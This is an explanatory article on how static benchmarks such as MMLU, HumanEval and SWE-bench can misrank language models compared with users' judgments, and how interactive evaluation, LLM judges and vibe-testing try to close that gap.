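# Why static benchmarks can miss the practical utility and user experience of large language models, and how interactive evaluation tries to close the gap

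## What static benchmarks score and what interactive evaluation changes

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to get answers, draft documents and write software. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing the models, with a way of scoring the results. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, journalists and customers use the scores to compare models.

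Most benchmarks are static, meaning that the test inputs and grading rule are the same for every model and every evaluator. This makes scores comparable, but it is also why many users complain that they learn too little from scores about whether a model explains things clearly, strikes a suitable tone or produces work they can use without redoing it. Interactive evaluation relaxes some of these constraints. A person, or a program simulating one, works with the model, or the evaluator can change the inputs or criteria along the way.

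### A question with an answer key

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is among the best-known tests of what a model knows. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected by hand from practice exams and other free sources online. One question is about what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply (A) increases, (B) decreases or (C) stays the same, or that (D) the effect is on the discount rate. The correct answer is A.

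Each prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, and ends with the new question, its four options and the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the four letters, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. There is no partial credit and no second turn. The score is the share of the 14,079 test questions that the model gets right, and guessing would earn about 25%.

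The model never writes a sentence in this procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the format because free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate and lacks a standard metric". The format also makes large-scale testing possible. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) draws on right-or-wrong records for 4,272 models and 13,232 MMLU questions, which no panel of human readers could have produced. But averaging the results hides differences between subjects, which matter even to someone who cares only about knowledge. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% overall in 2020, but 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

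### Code that has to pass tests

In coding benchmarks, the model writes code, which a computer then runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems written by hand because models had already trained on much of the public code. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and has to write the rest. The solution counts as correct if it passes unit tests, which call the function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

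The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems whose first generated solution passes the tests. It belongs to a family called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n solutions per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn from the n are all wrong. When k = 1, the expression simplifies to c/n, the success rate. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three of the sample problems, so its expected Pass@1 on a benchmark of just those three would be about 36%. On the full HumanEval benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 is closer to ordinary use, because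 someone waiting for a suggestion in a code editor has no hidden tests for finding the one good answer among a hundred.

A fixed scoring rule can also fail to catch wrong answers. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a HumanEval problem that asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a data type that does not keep order, and the original tests missed the mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore generated many more inputs and compared each solution's outputs with those of a reference solution. Their benchmark, HumanEval+, averages about 764 tests per problem, while HumanEval had fewer than ten. Scores fell by as much as 28.9%, and two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. Part of the gap between scores and user experience can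 therefore come from too little testing, which a better static benchmark fixes. But more tests still measure only whether the code is correct, not whether a reader can understand it.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes much closer to professional work. Its 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects. Each selected change had resolved a reported issue, usually a bug or a feature request, and had come with tests. The model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. It returns a list of edits, called a patch. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these failed before the original developer's fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that older functions still work. The issue counts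 as resolved if all the tests pass, even if the model's solution is very different from the developer's.

Later versions of SWE-bench change the tasks more than the method. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that people selected for clear wording and reliable tests, and on a Java counterpart with the same pass-or-fail measure. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes harder successors, such as SWE-bench Pro, in which the model has to explore a project at length. A model may now take many steps on such a task, opening files and running commands, but it interacts only with a computer. The person who reported the issue is not there to answer questions or to say that the fix is not what they needed.

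| | MMLU | HumanEval+ | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Question, four options, solved examples | Opening line and description of a function | Issue text and codebase |
| Grading rule | Letter matches the key | Function passes every test | Patch applies and the project's tests pass |
| Turns with a person | One prompt, one letter | One prompt, one function | One issue, one patch |
| Aggregation | Share of questions right | Pass@1 | Share of issues resolved |

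### Answers without a key

Much of what people want from a chat model can't be scored with a multiple-choice answer key or a test suite. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the Federal Reserve, put to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it that had been trained on conversations. Both answered correctly. A follow-up then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment.

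To measure that difference, evaluators often use pairwise comparison, in which a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, which depends on whether ties are counted. A model with 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties has a win rate of 55% with ties included and 61% without them.

The judge may be a person or another language model, known as an LLM judge. It receives the prompt, the responses and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Zheng and colleagues gave the Federal Reserve exchange to GPT-4, which preferred Vicuna-13B's reply and called it accurate. The preference is understandable, but the reply was inaccurate. It said the bond purchases might push mortgage rates up, when such purchases normally push them down.

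Zheng and colleagues also found that LLM judges have more systematic faults, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the other two judges did worse. They therefore asked for each verdict twice, once in each order, and recorded a win only when the two verdicts agreed. With such precautions, GPT-4 agreed with human voters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Newer judges still have systematic faults. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares LLM judges with human votes and finds that uncorrected win rates can rank models differently from the votes. Its proposed correction still needs a small set of human judgments.

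An evaluation can use pairwise comparison or an LLM judge without being interactive. MT-bench, the question set in the same work, has 80 two-turn questions whose second turns were written in advance. For example, after asking for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the evaluator tells every model to rewrite it with each sentence starting with the letter A, regardless of what the model wrote first.

### Three meanings of "interactive"

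Researchers use the word for at least three different departures from the static design, and it helps to keep them apart.

In the most literal form of interactive evaluation, a person works with the model. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had people use four models for five tasks, including crossword puzzles and summarising text. They collected 1,015 records of these interactions, including what each person typed and edited. They checked the results and also asked participants whether the help was useful or enjoyable. The researchers set the tasks and chose the measures for each one, but participants decided what to ask the model.

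Another approach is for the evaluator to change the test inputs, an idea that predates the widespread use of chat assistants. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) responded to benchmarks that became outdated too quickly. Models had reached the top of one popular language test within a year, yet still failed on simple examples. On the Dynabench website, people wrote examples meant to fool a model but remain clear to another person, who checked them. Developers then trained a stronger model, partly on the collected examples, and a new round began. In one of the slightly earlier projects that Dynabench built on, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models that scored above 90% on the standard datasets could not pass 50% on the later rounds. Dynabench did not change how answers were graded. Kiela and colleagues called it "a fairly conservative departure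 from the status quo" because the new datasets supported the same metrics as the old ones.

New inputs can reflect what different users want rather than try to trap the model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Habba and colleagues, 2026) rewords an exercise from MBPP+, a set of entry-level Python problems, for imagined users. The exercise is to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. A statistics student wants every step explained for a notebook, while a developer of production software wants the finished function and a very brief note. The original tests can still check either answer.

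Finally, the evaluator may change the judging criteria and keep the prompt the same. If the student and the developer see the same two correct functions, one with a page of explanation and one with none, they may well choose differently. Itzhak and colleagues describe EvalLM, a 2024 tool by Kim and colleagues, as letting users rewrite the grading rubric by hand. Kim and colleagues call this "interactive evaluation" in their paper's subtitle, although it does not require anyone to converse with the model.

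A method can make any one of these changes without the others, so the label "interactive" alone does not tell a reader what an evaluator tested. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues describe, makes all three changes. Visitors type whatever they like to two anonymous models, carry on the conversation and vote for the one they prefer by their own criteria.

### Vibe-testing

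Many users privately try a new model on a few of their own tasks and form an impression, a habit known as vibe-testing. Itzhak and colleagues define it as evaluation through interaction in which evaluators adapt both the inputs they test and the criteria they use to judge the outputs. They call the ways of varying a test "input dimensions" and the qualities that people judge "output dimensions". The stated aim is to capture "aspects of practical utility and user experience that standard benchmarks may miss", but whether vibe-testing does so is an empirical question.

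In one example, a user wants a concept explained to a non-technical audience through cooking. The user has chosen to ask for an explanation instead of a single fact, and has specified a familiar setting and a particular audience. A stricter prompt might require exactly three analogies, while a looser one might leave the audience unspecified. The user runs the same prompt on two models and compares the replies side by side, looking for an explanation that is clear, has the right tone and would feel familiar to the intended audience. Another user could run the same prompt and care about the same qualities, but weigh them differently and prefer the other model, even if both explanations are correct.

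Published reviews often work this way. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs Google Gemini 2.5 with 10 prompts*, the reviewer asked both models to explain quantum entanglement to a five-year-old, to a high school student and to "an adult who hates science". A physics answer key would not show which reply better suits the adult who hates science.

Some software developers use the term "vibe testing" more dismissively. In *Stop "vibe testing" your LLMs. It's time for real evals*, written for Google Labs, Wiltberger (2025) applies it to developers who adjust a prompt, run it a few times and keep going because the output "feels better". She objects that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so an apparent improvement over a handful of runs may be luck.

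## Why a sound test score can rank models differently from their users

A benchmark with clear questions, correct answers and faultless grading can still rank two models in the opposite order from a user. The score and the user's opinion are averages of different things, and writing both as formulas shows where they can differ.

Suppose a benchmark has N inputs, x₁ to x_N, and let c(m, x) be 1 if model m answers input x correctly and 0 if it does not. The model's score is

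S(m) = [c(m, x₁) + … + c(m, x_N)] / N

Now take a single user. Let q₁, q₂ and so on stand for the qualities of a response that this user cares about, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Correctness would be one of them. Others might be clarity and workflow fit, meaning how far the user can put a response to work without redoing it. The user attaches a weight to each quality, and the weights add up to 1. The usefulness of model m to this user is

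U(m) = average, over the user's own inputs x, of [w₁·q₁(m, x) + w₂·q₂(m, x) + …]

Real preferences are messier than a weighted sum. Many people would give no credit at all for the clarity of a wrong answer, for instance. But the simple version is enough to produce a reversal, as these invented numbers show:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Workflow fit | Usefulness with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Usefulness with weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
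|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.865 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.796 | 0.831 |

Someone who is learning to program and wants to follow every step might use the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For this person, model A scores 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.680, well behind model B. Someone who feeds the code into an automated process and rarely reads it might give correctness a weight of 0.9, which puts A ahead. A benchmark that measures only correctness, with perfect accuracy, ranks A first for both people.

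A leads B by 0.06 on correctness but trails by 0.30 on clarity and 0.10 on workflow fit. If a user weights clarity and fit equally, A wins only when correctness gets more than about 77% of the total weight. A reversal requires this kind of trade-off, because if A were at least as good as B on all three qualities, no set of weights could put B ahead.

### Four sources of disagreement

Even a user who cares only about correctness can rank models differently from a benchmark, because the user's mix of tasks may be different. Suppose 80% of the benchmark's problems ask for a new function and 20% ask for a bug fix. Model A solves 95% of the new functions and 70% of the bug fixes, so it scores 90%. Model B solves 85% and 80%, so it scores 84%. A user with the opposite mix, 80% bug fixes and 20% new functions, would get a correct answer from A 75% of the time and from B 81% of the time.

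Model rankings can shift even between similar tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths word problems, and finds that they agree much better after every model has had the same kind of preparation for each task. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how familiar each model already was with the task. This finding helps researchers who want to compare underlying ability, but most users take a model as it is, including its familiarity with particular tasks.

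Benchmarks can also rank models differently from users because they leave out qualities users care about, in effect giving those qualities zero weight. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) used economics to make this argument. It treated both a leaderboard (a public ranking by benchmark score) and the people who use models as consumers, and asked how closely their preferences match. Leaderboards ranked models by accuracy, not by size, speed or energy use, so GPT-3 could hold the top place on several tasks while being far too large for most researchers to run. In another of the paper's examples, two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task and the best one scores 92%. A small, fast model at 85% might be what many users need, but it would not top the leaderboard, so developers have little reason to build it.

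Leaving a quality out of a test does not distort the ranking if that quality rises and falls with correctness, and evidence suggests that this is often the case. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama 2 chat models on 160 standard benchmarks. More than 2,000 paid participants also compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5, on over 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human preferences. The exceptions were safety and adversarial prompts, where the correlation was mostly negative, and language assistance and open question answering, where there was hardly any.

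This is the best evidence against the whole argument, but it comes from a case where test scores and users were likely to agree. The four models had the same design and training but different sizes, and a larger version of a model is likely to be better at most things. This is close to the case where one model is better at everything and no weights can reverse the order. With only four models, the correlation can also be high if the test and the users rank them in roughly the same order. The result is much weaker evidence about two models from different companies, one of which may be more accurate and the other easier to read.

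Even if a benchmark measured every quality, users would still weigh those qualities differently, as the two users in the table do. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. Averaging users' votes does not solve this problem. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that the personal rankings of 115 active voters often differed widely from the overall ranking.

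The last source of disagreement is hidden in the phrase "the user's own inputs". The formula treats them as given, but people change what they type according to what the model can do. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older model, DALL-E 2, or to one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture by describing it in words, and a program scored how similar the results were. Afterwards the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. With Q as the average similarity, this let them split the improvement in two:

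total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

A fixed test measures the effect of changing the model while keeping the prompts the same. That effect accounted for 51% of the gain from DALL-E 3. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do. When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before they reached DALL-E 3, 58% of the improvement disappeared.

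In this experiment both brackets favoured the same model, so a fixed set of prompts would have understated the gap but still ranked the models correctly. The order would reverse only if the model that did worse on the fixed prompts led people to write much better prompts. That could happen more easily in text conversations than in a picture-matching task, because each message can respond to the previous answer, but the experiment did not test text conversations.

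### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can check, for example, an extraversion questionnaire against a person's true level of extraversion. A test's validity depends on the claim its score is used to support. Model A's score of 0.90 could be a good measure of how often it solves short programming exercises, a weaker measure of its coding ability in general, and a poor measure of how much it helps a particular programmer.

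In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers handle this. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% graded at least some answers by exact match with a key. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

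The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the review missed benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Still, the pattern closely fits the formulas. If few benchmarks contain real tasks, their inputs will often differ from a user's, and exact matching gives no credit for clarity or tone. Bean and colleagues show how the choice of inputs can mislead even in mathematics. The American AIME exam forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

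They do, however, consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. They have reservations about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

A benchmark's label can mislead in another way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

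BBQ tests models for social bias. For example, a question might state only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

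Desai and colleagues point out that a single general ability may drive scores on many tests, which would make the rankings similar even if each test were valid. Either way, a developer who adds five more multiple-choice benchmarks may learn very little about the qualities that the first one left out. Benchmarks graded by an LLM judge did form a fairly distinct group, so they seem to measure something else, but the correlations don't show whether that is the quality of the writing or the judge's preferences.

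*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should borrow from social scientists, who have long had to measure concepts that people define differently, such as democracy. Its method starts with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that a word carries. The evaluator narrows this to an explicit definition, builds instruments such as grading guidelines and scoring rules, and then uses them to take measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instruments.

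For usefulness, the explicit definition would be the list of qualities and weights in U(m). If the list is written down separately, people with no technical training can object that a quality is missing, which they can hardly do if the definition exists only as a few lines in a scoring program. Wallach and colleagues also answer the objection that current evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them". They think this is no longer enough for systems that so many people use outside research, although they admit that changing a whole field's habits will take a lot of work.

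In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that static benchmarks give researchers shared goals but are badly suited to showing how a system performs once people use it. Companies and governments still rely on the scores for release decisions, marketing and purchasing. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people and systems interact.

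They propose continually correcting early tests with what evaluators learn from real use. For example, monitoring might show that a model's code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The developer could then add a test of the code's legibility. They compare this process with car safety, where "crashworthy" came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Like Wallach and colleagues, they argue for a position, and neither paper measures how often test scores differ from users' judgments.

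### Faulty tests are a separate problem

Many benchmarks do not measure correctness properly, although we have assumed so far that they do. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500-task version of SWE-bench that it had helped to clean up in 2024. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

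The most common fault was that tests required details the task never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the issue text, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose it. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs.

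The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited problems, which were ones a strong model found hard. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If no model could pass those tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test problems or their solutions during training. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the correct change from only a fragment of one description. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so a rise in the score may not mean that the model has become better at programming.

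OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate panel of engineers marked 34.1%. Overly strict tests lowered scores by rejecting good solutions, and tests with poor coverage raised them by accepting incomplete ones. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to the original issues, which programmers wrote for colleagues, often as part of a long exchange. The text alone therefore does not always include everything the tests require.

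Saturation is a different kind of failure, in which the best models score so alike that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best score by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is

exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. By this measure 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, although only four of the benchmarks did so.

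The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. A 500-question test on which the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78% has an index of 0.94 with this adjustment and 0.25 without it. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changes much less.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation may mean models have mastered the task, so it is not always a bad sign. But it makes the qualities the test omits more important. If models A and B both scored 0.90 on correctness, every user who gave any weight to clarity or workflow fit would prefer B.

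Better tests, new problems and larger question sets can fix such faults, as HumanEval+ did for HumanEval, but they do not remove the four sources of disagreement. For example, maintainers of a software project can still reject code that passes every test.

### What fixed tests do well, and what they could repair

Fixed tests make scores comparable and repeatable, so anyone with access to the model should get nearly the same result. They are also cheaper than paying people to evaluate models. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. That is a lot for an academic group, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed more than 2,000 paid people to compare four models with GPT-3.5.

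A fixed test is also hard to skew toward the model an evaluator prefers. In the invented example, an evaluator can make either model win by choosing suitable weights. An evaluator who picks the prompts and criteria after seeing the answers has even more freedom, and may use it without noticing. An evaluator who uses a benchmark that someone else has already published can choose only which benchmark to report.

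Benchmarks also have a scientific defence. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case, including Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. Hardt replies that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its exact accuracy on another, but the order of the models often stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images made to be as unlike ImageNet's photographs as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

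Rankings carried over in the ImageNot experiment, where every design learned from the same data. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts Hardt's case but adds that rankings are stable only under that condition. The models people choose between today come from companies with different and mostly secret training data, so the argument that different inputs hardly matter is weakest for the comparison users care about.

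A better fixed test could greatly reduce the problem of different inputs. A company could take a few hundred requests from its own records, remove private details, write a marking scheme and use the same set for every new model. It could then compare the models with each other, but not compare its results with those of a company that had different requests. It would also need to replace the set as people's work changed.

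Static benchmarks can be extended to measure some of the qualities they omit. Speed and cost are easy to record, and a legibility test like the one Weidinger and colleagues suggest can be as fixed as a test of correctness. Tone and workflow fit are harder to add, because a fixed scoring rule for them has to match users' judgments, and only users can confirm that it does.

No fixed test can remove differences in how much users value each quality of a model, but its results can be reported in a way that doesn't hide them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards publish a separate score for each quality and let visitors set their own weights, so that everyone sees a personal ranking based on the same measurements. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a more automatic method, BenchAlign, which learns how much each existing benchmark question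 should count so that the final ranking matches a preferred one. The preferred rankings in its experiments came from reward models, which are programs trained to predict human preferences, so the method has not yet been shown to match the rankings of particular people. It also adds no new measurements, so if none of the existing questions relates to clarity, changing their weights will not reveal which model is clearer.

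A fixed set of inputs cannot capture user behaviour that depends on the model. An evaluator can replay recorded conversations, but the user's second message was a reply to some other model. If the evaluator writes follow-up questions in advance, they cannot add one when an answer is confusing or drop one that a clear answer makes unnecessary. To observe how users react, the evaluator needs a person in the conversation or a convincing substitute.

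## What users and product teams report that benchmarks missed

Most people who complain that a model is worse than its scores base their opinion on using it for a while rather than on an experiment. Surveys, reviews and complaints are useful for finding out which qualities people find missing from benchmark scores, but they don't reliably measure how often the scores mislead.

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited on sites such as X and Reddit, about how they judge models. Almost all had a technical background, nearly half called themselves AI or machine-learning experts, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of the 51, 82% had vibe-tested a model on their own prompts, and 86% had encountered one that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested.

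The 86% is less damning than it sounds. The published percentages imply that only 44 people answered this question and 38 said yes. A yes also required only that this had *ever* happened, so one surprising model in years of daily use was enough. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how closely their impressions match benchmark results in general, half of those who answered chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose 3 or below. These users seem to find benchmarks roughly right, though they remember exceptions.

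Of the people surveyed, 92% care about correctness when they judge a response, 59% about clarity and 41% about workflow fit. Most benchmarks already measure correctness, and few of these people want to replace it. But 61% thought benchmarks fail to measure workflow fit well, and 41% said the same of style, tone or personality. In their own tests, 74% used tasks from their work and 65% used side-by-side comparisons. About half said they make up their test prompts as they go, and only 10% keep a consistent set, so many would struggle to compare a new model with one they tried six months earlier.

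The survey's wording may have shaped some of these answers. Before the first question, participants read that the study was about behaviour "not captured by standard benchmarks" and saw a definition of vibe-testing that mentioned workflow, clarity, tone and ambiguity. The answer options included the same qualities. Itzhak and colleagues note that the qualities people find missing from benchmarks closely match those they test for themselves, but the introduction could have produced part of that match. People who volunteer for a survey about vibe-testing are also more likely than most to do it, so the 82% is weak evidence about users in general.

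### What people vary and what they judge

Itzhak and colleagues also studied how people compare models in public. They collected 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a subjective judgment. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to extract the passages in which someone tried a specific task and gave an opinion of the result, and to label each passage with the task, the models and the words of praise or complaint. They then removed false positives and corrected errors such as cut-off quotations.

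The language models grouped similar labels into proposed categories, such as putting "answer clarity" and "clear output" under clarity. The researchers made their own list by hand and reconciled it with the models' list. They then had a model relabel every passage using only the agreed categories and justify each choice with an exact quotation. The last step was to check for passages that fit no category and for categories without supporting passages.

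This produced seven input dimensions and eleven output dimensions. The examples in the tables are invented and all concern the treasurer of a running club who wants help with members who haven't paid their fees.

| Input dimension | What the user varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The kind of work | Writing a reminder, or fixing the spreadsheet formula that finds late payers |
| Task complexity | The number of steps and requirements | One reminder, or a year's schedule with different wording each month |
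| Real-world context | Whether the task has a concrete setting | "We have 60 members and many of them are retired" |
| Persona-based framing | The role the model should play, or its audience | "Explain this to someone who has never written a formula" |
| Underspecification level | How much the prompt leaves unsaid | "Deal with the late payers", with no definition of late |
| Constraint tightness | How strict the rules for the answer are | Under 80 words, with no exclamation marks |
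| Reference availability | Whether the prompt includes material to work from | The treasurer pastes in last year's reminder |

| Output dimension | What the user looks at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison setup | How the user obtains and compares answers | Two models get the same prompt, and the treasurer reads the replies side by side |
| Correctness | Whether the answer is right and meets the requirements | The list contains everyone who owes money and nobody else |
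| Clarity | How readable and well organised it is | Members can find the amount and the deadline at a glance |
| Cognitive load | How much the reader has to take in at once | The model explains one new function at a time, not five |
| Style and tone fit | Whether it suits the user and the occasion | The reminder doesn't sound like a debt collector |
| Workflow fit | Whether the user can put it to work without redoing it | The formula works when the treasurer pastes it into the club's spreadsheet |
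| Friction | Whether the model resists the user's instructions | It keeps restoring a paragraph that the treasurer deleted |
| Ambiguity handling | What it does with a vague request | It asks how many days count as late |
| Reliability | Whether the answer holds up when the user tries again | A second run finds the same late payers |
| Trustworthiness | Whether it avoids risky advice and needless refusals | It writes the reminder but advises against sending everyone the list of debtors |
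| Anthropomorphism | How human the exchange feels | The reply reads like a message from a colleague, not a form letter |

One of these categories, comparison setup, is a procedure rather than a quality of the answer. Two others, clarity and cognitive load, overlap, because a long, dense explanation would lose marks for both. A static benchmark could also easily include some of the categories, since a program can count words or run the same prompt ten times.

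The collection can't show how often people care about each quality. Itzhak and colleagues searched for comparisons with terms such as "feels", "vibes" and "works better for me", and left out reviews that discussed only benchmark scores. They chose the final 40 for variety, so the tables are best read as a list of qualities people sometimes notice.

### Scores as a way to rule models out

People who build or choose models professionally use benchmark scores but also do their own checks. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight from product work, eight from research and three from policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few thought a score could show whether a model was good enough for a particular job.

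Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while high scores rarely decided anything outside academia. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. A senior engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful to track from week to week but doesn't show which of two people is healthier.

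Academic researchers had less reason than product teams to worry about whether benchmark scores reflected practical usefulness. In research, a method that beats the previous best score counts as progress, and one interviewee said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product teams have to produce something people will use. An interviewee developing benchmarks for medical models found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. A chief technology officer said his company checked outputs by hand because the improvements it cared about were often subtle.

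Many interviewees responded to bad benchmarks by writing better, private ones based on their own tasks, sometimes with experts who helped design the grading. They wanted relevant static tests as much as interactive evaluation, although interviewees in all three groups also wanted human evaluation. One policy researcher valued "vibes-based" evaluation because a person can still try out a new kind of model when the old tests no longer apply to it.

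The interviews also complicate the claim that benchmarks seldom determine decisions. Hardy and colleagues tagged ten passages as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 in which the result influenced the decision, and two in which it made no difference. One interviewee could account for several passages, so these counts don't show how many people or decisions were involved. Some of the 19 interviewees were recruited through professional contacts or recommended by other interviewees, and 16 were men. The interviews took place in September 2024, before the arrival of the models that people now leave to work alone for hours.

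### Reviews of late-2026 models

In the review *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for about a week on coding, writing and office work for the media company Every. They had considered its predecessor the most powerful coding model they had tried, but slow and hard to understand. They found the new model better at coding, and in Shipper's words it "speaks like a regular person". He moved all his coding tasks to it but kept a rival product for most of his other daily work.

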